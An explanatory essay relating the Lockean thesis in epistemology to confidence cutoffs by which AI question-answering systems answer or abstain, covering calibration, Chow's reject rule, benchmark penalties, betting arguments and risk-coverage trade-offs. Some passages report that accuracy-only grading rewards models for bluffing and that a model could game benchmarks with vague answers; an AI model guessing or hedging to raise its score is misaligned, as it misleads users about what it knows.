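# Abstention cutoffs in machine learning and the Lockean thesis about belief

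## What is the Lockean thesis, and how does an answer-or-abstain rule resemble it?

According to the Lockean thesis in epistemology, it is rational to believe a claim outright exactly when it is rational to be confident enough that the claim is true. Richard Foley named the thesis after John Locke in 1992. Engineers use a rule with the same structure in question-answering systems. The system scores its best answer, gives that answer if the score passes a cutoff, and otherwise replies with something like "I don't know".

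Suppose a language model is asked where the mathematician Emmy Noether was born, and its best answer, Erlangen, has a score of 0.82. The model should answer if the cutoff is 0.75 and abstain if it is 0.9. It is harder to say whether the model believes that Noether was born in Erlangen. One person might say it does, because 0.82 is high. Another might reply that a number attached to a piece of text is not a belief, however high the number is.

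### Credence, belief and assertion

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Outright belief is the all-or-nothing attitude of taking a claim to be true. Keefe (2024) illustrates the difference in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*. She would say yes if asked whether London is in England, and also if asked whether Bern is in Switzerland, so she believes both claims outright, but she is more confident of the first.

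To suspend judgement on a claim is to have considered it and neither believe nor disbelieve it. A person who has never heard of Noether has not suspended judgement about her birthplace, because they have never considered the question. To assert a claim is to put it forward as true, which is an act rather than an attitude. People believe many things they never assert, and liars assert things they do not believe.

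Dylan Dodd, whose argument Keefe examines, thinks that believing something outright cannot just be having a high credence in it, unless that credence is 1. If Noether turns out to have come from Munich, someone who believed "Erlangen" was wrong, but someone who only judged "Erlangen" to be 82% likely was not thereby wrong, since that judgement left an 18% chance of another answer. On this argument, the belief and the high credence must be different things. Keefe answers that this treats a credence of 0.82 as if it were a judgement about a probability, which defenders of a lower threshold need not accept. She adds that the same treatment causes trouble for Dodd's own view, because someone who judges a claim to be 100% likely is not vindicated when it comes out true, as they may have been lucky.

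### Foley's two claims

Foley made two claims that are easy to confuse. The first, the threshold view, is that to believe something is just to be "sufficiently confident of its truth for our attitude to be one of belief" (Foley, quoted in Silva 2024, *The Lockean Thesis*). The second, the Lockean thesis, is that it is rational to believe something if and only if it is rational to have a high enough credence in it. Foley took the second claim to follow from the first.

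Lee and Silva deny that the Lockean thesis follows so easily from the view that belief is high confidence. On their account, norms for confidence become norms for belief only if each particular belief is the same state as some particular high confidence. They argue that this identity fails because of "mistuned knowledge", their term for knowledge without rational confidence. Roughly, a person might know something but have more or less confidence in it than her evidence supports. Her belief would then be rational and her confidence would not, which could not happen if the two were a single state. The thesis also does not depend on the view. Silva notes that philosophers who take belief and credence to be distinct attitudes typically reject both claims, but such a philosopher could still hold that the two attitudes ought to correspond.

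Silva splits the thesis into two halves. The first is that it is rational to believe a claim *only if* it is rational to be confident enough of it, which makes high credence necessary. The second replaces "only if" with "if", which makes high credence sufficient. The lottery paradox, the most famous objection to the thesis, is usually a problem for the sufficient half. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025), a logic paper, states the thesis formally. It is rational to believe a statement φ provided that its probability *P*(φ) passes a threshold λ. An agent's Lockean belief set is then the set of all statements whose probability passes λ. Taken literally, "provided that" gives only the sufficient half, while Foley's "just in case" gives both.

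Whether Locke held any of this is debatable. Hawthorne and Bovens (1999), in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief*, credit him with the proposal that belief corresponds to a sufficiently high degree of confidence, while Silva speaks only of suggestive remarks. In the fourth book of *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*, Locke describes belief as receiving a proposition for true without certain knowledge, which sounds like outright belief. He also describes degrees of assent, from full assurance down to conjecture, doubt and distrust, and wants assent to be firmer or weaker in proportion to the balance of probability. In one of his examples, a Dutch ambassador tells the king of Siam that water in Holland sometimes grows hard enough to bear an elephant. The king, who has only this testimony for the claim and all his experience against it, concludes that the ambassador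 is lying.

Locke's chapter on probability doesn't set a level at which belief begins. The closest he comes is his remark that some propositions border so closely on certainty that people act on them as if someone had demonstrated them. Silva's cautious description seems to fit the text better, since Locke provides the scale but the threshold comes mostly from Foley.

Silva finds little agreement about how high the threshold should be, except that it is a number or an interval somewhere between 0.5 and 1. A coherent person's credences in a claim and its negation sum to 1. If the threshold were below 0.5, both credences could exceed it, and she would count as believing both the claim and its negation. If disbelieving a claim is the same as believing its negation, the threshold also determines when she suspends judgement. With a threshold of 0.75, she believes a claim if her credence is above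 0.75, disbelieves it if her credence is below 0.25, and suspends judgement in between.

Any exact threshold looks arbitrary, though, because there seems to be no reason to choose 0.75 over 0.749. Some philosophers avoid this problem by setting the threshold at 1, the only value on the upper part of the scale that differs in kind from its neighbours. Keefe points out that people are so rarely certain that, on this view, they would believe almost nothing. She thinks it better to accept that "belief" is vague and that some states are borderline beliefs.

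The threshold may also change with context. In an example Keefe discusses, a person unhesitatingly believes that the bank is open on Saturday, then holds back when she learns that a friend's life depends on it. Her evidence has not changed, and arguably neither has her credence, but she now needs a higher credence before she will call it belief.

### Scores, cutoffs and the two ways to be wrong less often

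Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) observe in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that machine-learning models always make a prediction, even when it is likely to be inaccurate, and that this can have severe consequences when people rely on the predictions to make decisions. Methods that let a system answer some inputs and abstain on the rest are called selective prediction, or selective classification when the answers are labels from a fixed list, such as "benign" and "malignant".

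A confidence score is the number a system attaches to a candidate answer. The score can come from any source and need not be a true probability. The cutoff is the value the score must pass for the system to give the answer. An abstention is a reply that gives no answer.

Suppose a system with a cutoff of 0.75 is given 100 questions, answers 60 and gets 9 of those wrong. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 60%. Its selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, is 9 out of 60, or 15%. Its unconditional error rate, the share of all questions that receive a wrong answer, is 9%. A system can lower its unconditional error rate by answering more accurately or by answering fewer questions, so the rate is hard to interpret without the coverage.

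Scores are calibrated when they match how often the answers are correct, so that 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. Testing the 0.82 on "Erlangen" requires counting how many are right among many answers with scores near 0.82, because looking up where Noether came from only checks that one answer. For a cutoff to be useful, the scores must also separate right answers from wrong ones. A system that is right on 60% of questions and gives every answer a score of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated overall, but any cutoff will make it answer everything or nothing.

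Engineers can apply the cutoff outside the model, with a few lines of code that withhold any answer whose score is below the cutoff, or they can state it in the prompt and have the model apply it to itself. The prompt in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) instructs the model to answer only if its probability of being correct is greater than a given figure, and otherwise to return exactly "IDK". It includes two worked examples before the real question. One asks for the capital of France, with the reply "Paris", and the other asks which whole number an unnamed person privately chose yesterday, with the reply "IDK".

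Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, studies prompts of the same type and states the rule precisely. A policy complies with a threshold *t* if it answers exactly when its own probability of being correct exceeds *t*. This definition includes both of Silva's halves, since exceeding the threshold is both necessary and sufficient for answering. If an extra filter sometimes blocked high-scoring answers, exceeding the threshold would still be necessary but no longer sufficient.

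### Where the number comes from

The score of 0.82 could have come from any of four usual sources, and they do not measure quite the same thing.

The most direct source of a score is token probabilities. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact string. If "Erlangen" takes two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.91, its score is about 0.82. But one answer can have many wordings. If the model would sometimes write "Erlangen" and sometimes "the city of Erlangen", each string gets only part of the answer's total probability.

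A yes-or-no question reduces this problem. *Are language models rational?* (2024) proposes asking "Is it the case that *p*?" and dividing the probability that the next token is "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If the model gives 0.41 to "yes", 0.09 to "no" and 0.50 to other tokens, the result is 0.41 / 0.50, or 0.82. The division is needed because a model may reply with something irrelevant, such as that as an AI language model it cannot address such issues, and its tendency to do so should not count as doubt about *p*.

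P(True) is the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. Moon opens a fresh chat, shows the model its own earlier answer, and offers "true" and "false" as lettered options. Moon then takes the probabilities of the two letters and averages them over both orders of the options, to cancel any bias towards the one listed first. The exact wording of the answer matters less for P(True) than for token probabilities, because the model judges the answer instead of producing it again.

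One can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be right and get a confidence stated in words, such as "82%". Moon asks for this figure in a second turn, after the answer. It is easy to collect even when a company keeps its model's token probabilities private. But the figure is itself generated text, and earlier research that Moon cites found that such figures tend to be too high.

The last source is agreement among sampled answers. Language models usually choose their tokens with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. We can ask the question 50 times, group the replies that mean the same thing, and use the largest group's share as the score. If 41 of the 50 replies name Erlangen, the score is 0.82. This takes 50 runs instead of one and requires a way to decide which replies mean the same thing. If the model gives the same wrong answer every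 time, the score is still 1.

The four numbers can differ for the same answer. "Erlangen" might score 0.82 by agreement and 0.97 by the model's own report, so a system with a cutoff of 0.9 would withhold the answer if it used the first score and give it if it used the second. Moon warns that P(True) is not a probability of being correct until someone has recalibrated it, which means fitting a correction from raw scores to the share of correct answers on questions with known answers. Whether any of these numbers should be called a "credence" is a separate dispute that does not affect how the rule runs.

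### The correspondence

The two vocabularies line up as follows, with the Noether question as the example and 0.75 as both the threshold and the cutoff.

| Lockean thesis | Answer-or-abstain rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in a claim | Confidence score of a candidate answer | 0.82 |
| Lockean threshold | Cutoff | 0.75 |
| Outright belief | Given answer | "Erlangen" |
| Suspension of judgement | Abstention | "I don't know", had the score been 0.6 |

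Which of Foley's claims the rule resembles depends on where engineers put the cutoff. A threshold stated to the model is a norm for what the model ought to do, and the model can fail to follow it. The rule then resembles the Lockean thesis, which is also a norm. If outside code applies the cutoff, the system can't fail to follow it, because counting an answer as good enough to give consists in the score passing. That rule is closer in form to the threshold view.

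An abstention cutoff can also be lower than one half, the minimum for a Lockean threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses prompts that set the threshold anywhere from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. With a cutoff of 0.3, a system will give an answer it scores at 0.35, although by its own score the answer is more likely wrong than right. Such a guess is sensible in a pub quiz, where a wrong answer carries no penalty, but few people would call it a belief.

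This comparison is an interpretation, and machine-learning researchers do not appear to make it themselves. Moon derives the rule from how the replies are scored and traces it to a reject rule that Chow published in 1970, more than twenty years before Foley's paper. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* discusses the thesis by name, but it is about how an agent should revise her beliefs. Some philosophical work on classifiers describes a neutral output as suspended judgement, which covers only the bottom row of the table.

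"Belief" is the one word the two literatures share, but Moon does not use it in Foley's sense. The "belief answer" in his experiments is the model's reply when the prompt tells it never to abstain, so it is the model's best guess, however poor. On Foley's account, a best guess with a credence of 0.3 is not a belief. By "threshold-independent beliefs", Moon means the probabilities behind the decisions, which an epistemologist would call credences.

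### Three places where it may fail

An answer-or-abstain rule governs what a model outputs, whereas the Lockean thesis is about belief, which is an attitude. Suppose a hospital and a trivia website run the same model, the hospital with a cutoff of 0.9 and the website with 0.75. "Erlangen" scores 0.82 in both, so the website's users get an answer and the hospital's do not, though nothing inside the model differs. Someone who lets the Lockean threshold move with the stakes can say that the model believes the answer on the website but not in the hospital, just as in the case of the bank. But the person at the bank notices the stakes and responds to them, while a model behind an outside cutoff may have no information about the cutoff. If any belief differs, it is more plausibly that of the whole system, including the cutoff. The simpler description is that the model's state is the same in both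 places and only the rule for passing on its answers differs. Giving an answer also looks more like making an assertion than having a belief, and philosophers disagree about whether a high probability is enough for assertion.

Abstention covers several states that epistemologists distinguish. Suppose the model's only candidate answer is "Munich", with a score of 0.05, so the system abstains. If the score is a credence, the model's credence that Noether did *not* come from Munich is 0.95, which the Lockean thesis counts as disbelief rather than suspension of judgement. The system also says "I don't know" when the model has no idea at all, and when it has two good candidates at 0.45 each. Other abstentions have nothing to do with confidence. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention in language models, defines abstention as the refusal to provide an answer and examines it from the perspectives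 of the query, the model and human values. A model that declines to explain how to make a poison may have a correct explanation with a very high score. In one of the prompts in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the model signals low confidence by choosing an option that asks a second, oracle model for help, which is closer to delegating a question than to suspending judgement on it.

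Another difference is that a credence attaches to a claim, such as that Noether came from Erlangen, while most confidence scores concern whether an answer is correct, which depends on the question, the wording and the person or program doing the grading. If the answer sheet lists "Erlangen" as Noether's birthplace, a grader will mark "Bavaria" wrong even though she was born there. A well-calibrated score for "Bavaria" would therefore be low, while a well-informed credence that she came from Bavaria would be high. Moon acknowledges that lists of accepted answers can be incomplete, so the same mismatch occurs when a list omits a good answer. The yes-or-no method is closer to measuring a credence because it asks about a claim directly, but someone has to supply the claim. On an open question, the system must first find its own candidate answer, and it then scores the chance that the candidate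 will be accepted.

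## How do the costs of error fix the cutoff?

Philosophers have found it hard to justify any exact Lockean threshold. Engineers face the same choice when they set a cutoff, but they can calculate it from how bad a wrong answer would be compared with no answer, and how good a right answer would be. Some philosophers calculate the Lockean threshold in the same way, from how good it is to believe a truth and how bad it is to believe a falsehood.

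### Chow's reject rule

In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of labelling it. A machine that reads handwritten digits, for example, could pass the illegible ones to a clerk. In Chow's model, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* presents it, a wrong label has one cost, a rejection has another, and the goal is to minimize the expected cost. The best strategy is to reject an input whenever labelling it has a higher expected cost than rejecting it.

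Suppose a misread digit costs £1, sending a digit to the clerk costs £0.25, and a correct reading costs nothing. If the machine's best label has probability *p* of being right, labelling the digit costs (1 − *p*) × £1 on average. That is less than £0.25 when *p* is greater than 0.75, so the cutoff is 0.75. More generally, if an error costs 1 and a rejection costs *d*, the cutoff is 1 − *d*. A cheaper clerk means a higher cutoff, and a clerk who costs £1 or more per digit is never worth calling.

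This calculation uses the true probability of being right, which engineers rarely have. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports that these thresholds gave better results on remote-sensing images. Suppose the digit reader is overconfident about sevens, so that only 70% of the digits it labels as sevens with a score of 0.8 are sevens. A cutoff of 0.75 accepts these labels, although at 70% the digits should go to the clerk. Raising the cutoff for sevens alone would send them there, whereas raising it for every digit would also send the clerk many digits that the machine reads well. The costs therefore give a cutoff for the probability of being right, but someone still has to work out which raw score corresponds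 to it.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, apply the same reasoning to language models. They give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −*L* for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being correct, answering earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*.

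The expected score for answering is greater than 0, the score for abstaining, exactly when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). Chow's rule gives the same result. Compared with a correct answer, an abstention loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + *L*, so an abstention loses *d* = 1/(1 + *L*) times as many points as an error. Chow's cutoff, 1 − *d*, is therefore *L*/(1 + *L*).

With a penalty of 3, the cutoff is 3/4. A model whose credence in "Erlangen" is 0.8 should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. With a credence of 0.7, it should abstain, because its expected score from answering is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points. The table gives the same calculation for the four penalties that Kalai and colleagues use.

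| Penalty *L* | Cutoff | Expected score at 0.8 | Expected score at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

A scoring rule can create the same incentive without a penalty by giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an error and partial credit for abstaining. If an abstention earns 0.75 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues find this version easier to understand, since the credit for abstaining equals the cutoff.

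OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. This ranking does not settle the cutoff, because any penalty greater than zero for a wrong answer is consistent with it. Someone has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and that varies from case to case. For example, an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift.

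### What accuracy-only grading rewards

A test that counts only correct answers has a penalty of 0, which puts the cutoff at 0. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its expected score is about 1/365 of a point, compared with 0 for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this kind of grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. The proof assumes that some answer would earn the point. At least one answer must then have a probability above zero, so giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining.

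Results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, show how a penalty for errors can change which model ranks higher. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and abstained on 2.6%. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model, even though it made nearly four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini ranks higher once the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.08 points, which corresponds to a cutoff of just under 8%. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5-mini averages −0.05 points per question and o4-mini −0.56, so both score below the zero they would have got by never answering.

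To find out how common such grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations from four popular leaderboards, as they stood around mid-2025. Nine of the ten essentially gave no credit for "I don't know". These included the multiple-choice exams MMLU-Pro and GPQA, several sets of mathematics and reasoning problems, and SWE-bench, where a faulty software patch scores the same as an admission that the model has no solution. The exception was WildBench, in which language models grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6. An abstention would probably get 3 or 4, so bluffing may score higher than abstaining there too.

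Kalai and colleagues chose these tests for their influence, so the result does not cover all evaluations. They mention that BBQ, a test of social bias on a separate safety leaderboard, lists "I don't know" as the correct answer to many of its questions. Abstaining also makes little sense in some of the ten tests. IFEval, for example, asks for a long summary without commas, and it is unclear what a model would be admitting by saying "I don't know". But the survey supports the narrower claim that the best-known scores reward guessing. It does not settle whether those scores explain why models guess. Kalai and colleagues think they do, because developers choose their data, architectures and algorithms with the scores in mind.

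Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which means writing the scoring rule next to the question. The prompt might say that a correct answer earns 1 point and an incorrect one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be correct. If there is no penalty, the prompt tells the model to make its best guess. When the prompts for the two OpenAI models included the best-guess instruction, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and overtook o4-mini on accuracy, by 21.8% to 20.2%. It had apparently been losing points by withholding some correct answers. Kalai and colleagues also report an experiment on four frontier models in support of the proposal.

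They concede that people seldom state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use. Sorting replies into correct, incorrect and abstaining also leaves out hedged answers like "I would guess Erlangen".

### The value of a true belief

Easwaran (2016), in *Dr. Truthlove*, imagines an author who loves believing true things and hates believing false ones. Suppose that a true belief is worth *R* to her, a false belief costs her *W*, and suspending judgement is worth 0. If her credence in a claim is *c*, believing it is worth

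*c* × *R* − (1 − *c*) × *W*

on average. This is greater than 0 exactly when *c* is greater than *W*/(*R* + *W*).

If *R* = 1 and *W* = *L*, this is the formula of Kalai and colleagues. Setting *R* to 1 loses no generality, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of *W* to *R*. If Dr. Truthlove thinks a false belief is three times as bad as a true belief is good, her Lockean threshold is 0.75. She believes that Noether came from Erlangen if her credence is 0.8 and suspends judgement if it is 0.7.

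In *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, Dorst defends the Lockean thesis using this result, which he credits Easwaran with proving first. He writes the cost of a false belief as a negative number, so his formula looks different but gives the same threshold. If a true belief is worth 1 and a false one −2, the threshold is 2/3. Dorst wants to reduce beliefs to credences, whereas Easwaran wants to explain talk of credences in terms of beliefs.

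The derivation assumes that a rational person chooses whichever beliefs she expects to be most accurate, and that no other requirement, such as consistency, limits her choice. It also assumes that the value of all her beliefs together is the sum of their separate values, and that every claim has the same *R* and *W*. A benchmark meets these last two conditions because its author adds up the marks and applies one penalty throughout. They are less obviously true of people. Dorst argues that the thesis holds without the assumption that values add up, so long as the order in which someone considers claims makes no difference to what she should believe. He rejects the assumption that *R* and *W* are the same for every claim.

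He also argues that *W* must be larger than *R*, which puts the threshold above one half. Otherwise someone about to toss a fair coin could believe both that it will land heads and that it will land tails, and the true belief would gain her more than the false one lost, which would be absurd. A benchmark doesn't need this restriction, because a model gives only one answer to each question.

But Dorst ends up allowing some thresholds below one half. In his example, Steve holds 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery, and 520 other people hold one each. Asked who will win, Dorst would say "I think Steve will", and he takes "think" and "believe" to express the same attitude. On his account, the question presupposes an answer, and this makes a wrong answer count for less. Suppose the threshold starts at 2/3. If the cost of a false belief about who will win falls from 2 to 0.923, the threshold drops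 to just below 0.48, and Dorst believes that Steve will win. The threshold for believing that Steve will lose also rises, so Dorst can't believe both.

An open rubric that replaces a penalty with "make your best guess" changes the cutoff in much the same way. On Dorst's view, then, even a guess that is probably wrong can express a belief. This seems too generous. If someone says outright that she believes Steve will win, most listeners would expect her to be more than 48% confident. Another worry is that a threshold free to move with every claim and context could fit any pattern of beliefs. Dorst replies that the threshold cannot move so freely, because it depends on the priorities of the inquiry and must still rule out believing both a claim and its negation.

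### Beliefs as bets

Dorst describes believing a claim as a bet that pays *R* if the claim is true and loses *W* if it is false. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (van Eijck and Renne, 2014) builds a logic on a similar idea, in which an agent believes a claim when she assigns it a probability above a fixed betting threshold.

Imagine a ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true and nothing if it is false. Someone with a Lockean threshold of 0.75 should be willing to pay 75 cents for a ticket on anything she believes. She gains 25 cents if the claim is true and loses 75 if it is false, the same three-to-one ratio of loss to gain as with a penalty of 3. If she does not believe a claim, her credence is at most 0.75, so she should be willing to sell a ticket on it for 75 cents.

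Suppose there are three horses in a race, exactly one will win, and she believes of each horse that it will lose. She buys three tickets for $2.25. Two of the horses lose, so she gets $2 back and ends up 25 cents short whichever horse wins. This sure loss shows that no credences could justify her beliefs at a threshold of 0.75. Her credences that each horse will lose must add up to 2, so they can't all be 0.75 or more. With a threshold of 0.6, the tickets would cost $1.80 and she would make 20 cents.

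Rothschild proved in 2021 that this kind of test works in general. Call a set of beliefs "almost Lockean" if some assignment of credences puts every claim in the set at or above the threshold and every other claim at or below it, so that a claim exactly at the threshold can go either way. A set is almost Lockean exactly when no combination of these purchases and sales guarantees a loss. Scoring beliefs for accuracy, with *W*/*R* held fixed, gives an equivalent test, which a set passes when no weighting of the claims by importance makes some other set score higher however the world turns out. *Dutch Strategies Accuracy Dominance Lockean Beliefs and their Plannings* (2025) extends the betting results to plans for revising beliefs.

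The proof starts from a pattern of all-or-nothing beliefs and determines whether any credences fit, whereas Dorst's argument starts from credences. One might object to the obligation to sell bets. It is natural to expect people to bet on what they believe, but a person who has suspended judgement may reasonably refuse to bet at all, and Rothschild accepts that the obligation to sell is less obvious.

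An evaluator who applied the test by looking only at which questions a language model answers, and not at its confidence scores, would learn very little. Most benchmark questions are logically unrelated, so nearly any pattern of answers and abstentions fits some set of credences. A useful test would need questions whose answers constrain one another, as with the three horses. Even then, a model could pass without having any credences.

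### Practical and epistemic costs

The two formulas agree because they describe the same kind of gamble, in which someone can win one amount, lose another, or decline and neither gain nor lose. She breaks even when her probability of winning equals the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. The agreement does not show that answering is a way of believing, because buying a lottery ticket is also a gamble of this kind, and it is not a way of believing that the ticket will win.

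The amounts also measure different things. A misread digit loses money and an invented weight limit endangers people in the lift, so those amounts measure practical harm. Easwaran's and Dorst's *R* and *W* are epistemic, meaning they measure how good or bad it is to be right or wrong, apart from any further consequences. Benchmark marks fall in between. A wrong answer on SimpleQA harms nobody, and the mark depends only on whether the grader finds the answer correct, so a benchmark penalty is closer to Dr. Truthlove's *W* than the harms behind a hospital's cutoff would be.

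Practical costs could also count towards *W* under pragmatic encroachment, a view defended by Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath. On this view, what a person knows or is justified in believing depends partly on her practical stakes. Roughly, she is justified in believing a claim only if it is rational for her to act as though it were true. This fits the case of the person at the bank whose friend's life is at stake. It would also let a hospital's high cutoff be a high Lockean threshold, so the answer-or-abstain rule would match the thesis closely.

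Jacob Ross and Mark Schroeder object to accounts like this, which treat belief as just a credence high enough for one's present purposes. They argue that a rational person does not lose a belief merely because somebody offers her a new bet. They understand belief as a disposition to treat a claim as true in one's reasoning, which can remain even when the stakes are too high to act on it. If they are right, the hospital's cutoff determines when it is wise to give an answer, and the threshold for belief could be the same in the hospital as anywhere else.

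Wheeler (2014), in *Character Matching and the Locke Pocket of Belief*, thinks that practical costs matter for belief only through their ratio, and that their total size makes no difference. This matches the formula, where multiplying both *R* and *W* by 1,000 leaves the threshold unchanged. In Wheeler's example, a farmer's pigs and children are at risk from a new strain of *E. coli* that infects a third of each group. An antibiotic kills 1 in 15 of the pigs and children who take it. Without treatment, infected pigs nearly always recover, but infected children rarely survive. The farmer gives the antibiotic only to his children. He has far more to lose if it harms a child than if it harms a pig, but he also has far more to gain from treating a child.

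Wheeler says the farmer fully believes the antibiotic is non-toxic to his children but toxic to his pigs, since on this account fully believing something means being disposed to act as if it were true. That is hard to accept, because the farmer knows the risk is the same for both. It seems better to say he has one opinion about the antibiotic and makes two decisions about using it. So the example seems to support keeping practical costs out of *W*. An engineer who sets a cutoff by the harm of errors is then deciding when the system should answer, and that decision doesn't settle what, if anything, the system believes.

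A single cost for all errors can also be too simple. Kalai and colleagues point out that overestimating a lift's capacity is especially dangerous. If the limit is probably 1,000 kg but might be 800 kg, the safest useful answer may be 800. A cutoff applied to the most probable answer would lead the system either to answer 1,000 or to abstain.

### Informative claims

Someone who is 82% confident that Noether came from Erlangen might be 97% confident that she came from Germany. With a threshold of 0.9, that person should believe only the second claim, although it is less informative. Someone who cared only about avoiding error could meet that goal very well by believing only truisms.

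Decades before Easwaran, Carl Hempel and Isaac Levi asked what to believe given one's epistemic values. They thought that the value of a true belief should reflect how informative it is. If a false belief has a value of −3 and an ordinary true belief has a value of 1, the threshold is 3/(1 + 3), or 0.75. If a true belief about the city has a value of 2 because it is more informative, the threshold for "Erlangen" falls to 3/(2 + 3), or 0.6, and a credence of 0.82 is well above that.

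An informative claim may deserve a lower threshold, but only if being informative raises the reward by a larger factor than the penalty. If the reward and the penalty for a claim about the city both double, to 2 and 6, the threshold is 6/(2 + 6), which is still 0.75. The penalty might not double, because a person who wrongly believes "Erlangen" may still be right about the country. But a precise error can also mislead people more than a vague one.

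Dorst makes the value of a truth depend on the question someone is trying to answer. A physicist who wonders whether black holes destroy information gains little from learning that a garbage disposal destroys spoons, but a detective looking for a murder weapon might gain a lot. Dorst still distinguishes his approach from Hempel's and Levi's, which require beliefs to include everything that follows from them. He thinks only this requirement keeps them from arriving at the Lockean thesis.

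A benchmark that gives 1 point for every correct answer doesn't measure how informative the answers are. A model could exploit this by answering "Germany" or "Europe" when asked where something is, since a vaguer answer is more likely to be correct. The list of accepted answers normally prevents this by fixing how much detail a reply needs. Ordinary conversation has no such list, so a system designed only to pass its cutoff has an incentive to give vague answers.

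### What a threshold throws away

Richard Jeffrey, who held that credences can serve in place of beliefs, objected that the Lockean thesis lets people discard good information. As Wheeler reports the objection, any precise degree of confidence above the threshold is replaced by the label "full belief". With a threshold of 0.75, credences of 0.76 and 0.99 get the same label. Suppose a machine learning model gives the answer "Erlangen" a score of 0.82. If it outputs the score, a website with a cutoff of 0.75 can use the answer and a hospital with a cutoff of 0.9 can reject it. If it outputs only that the answer cleared 0.75, the hospital can't tell whether to use it.

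Scott Sturgeon, whose reply Wheeler discusses, argues that people rarely have such precise information to throw away. Everyday evidence is usually rough, so it might support a confidence between 0.85 and 1 but no exact figure. In Sturgeon's view, having that range of confidence works just like believing. This is a good reply for people but less convincing for language models, since a model's score is always an exact number. Still, if nobody has checked the score's calibration, most of its decimal places may mean nothing.

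Wheeler, though critical of Sturgeon's account, describes a case in which the exact probability would be useless. A patient named Claudius has drunk from one of two bottles in the dark, and his doctor must choose between rest and pumping his stomach. Rest is worth 1 if he drank from bottle A and 0.1 if he drank from B. Pumping is worth 0 for A and 0.9 for B. Rest is the better treatment whenever the probability of A is above about 0.44, so once Claudius says that A is more likely than B, the doctor can choose rest without asking for a precise probability. If pumping became safer, its payoffs would change and the doctor might need that probability.

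Dorst answers differently. On his view, a person who believes something still has her credence. Saying that she believes it is like saying that a student who scored 98 got an A. The grade leaves out detail, but the score still exists, and often people only want to know the grade. Information is lost only when the believer reports her belief without her credence.

This suggests that an answer-or-abstain system should simply show its score to the user. But Kalai and colleagues caution that some users ignore low-confidence warnings. A user who sees "Erlangen (31% confident)" may remember only "Erlangen".

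## How does the cutoff trade coverage against error?

The harm that errors would cause can determine which answers a system should give, but not how many questions it will leave unanswered or how many of its answers will be wrong. Both depend on the scores the answers get. For example, a hospital might calculate that it needs a cutoff of 0.9 and then find that its system answers one question in fifty.

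El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define a selective classifier as an ordinary predictor, which has an answer for every input, paired with a selection function, which determines whether to use that answer. With a cutoff rule, the selection function only checks whether the score is high enough, so an engineer can make the system more or less cautious by adjusting the cutoff while keeping the same predictor.

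### The risk-coverage curve

Suppose a system is asked ten questions about where mathematicians were born. Its best answers have scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30. The scores are calibrated, so each one is the chance that the answer is right. The system gives an answer if its score is at or above the cutoff. The table shows what happens as the cutoff falls and the system gives one more answer at a time.

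| Answers given | Lowest score among them | Coverage | Expected errors | Expected selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 10% | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 20% | 0.07 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 30% | 0.17 | 5.7% |
| 4 | 0.85 | 40% | 0.32 | 8.0% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 50% | 0.52 | 10.4% |
| 6 | 0.70 | 60% | 0.82 | 13.7% |
| 7 | 0.60 | 70% | 1.22 | 17.4% |
| 8 | 0.50 | 80% | 1.72 | 21.5% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 90% | 2.32 | 25.8% |
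| 10 | 0.30 | 100% | 3.02 | 30.2% |

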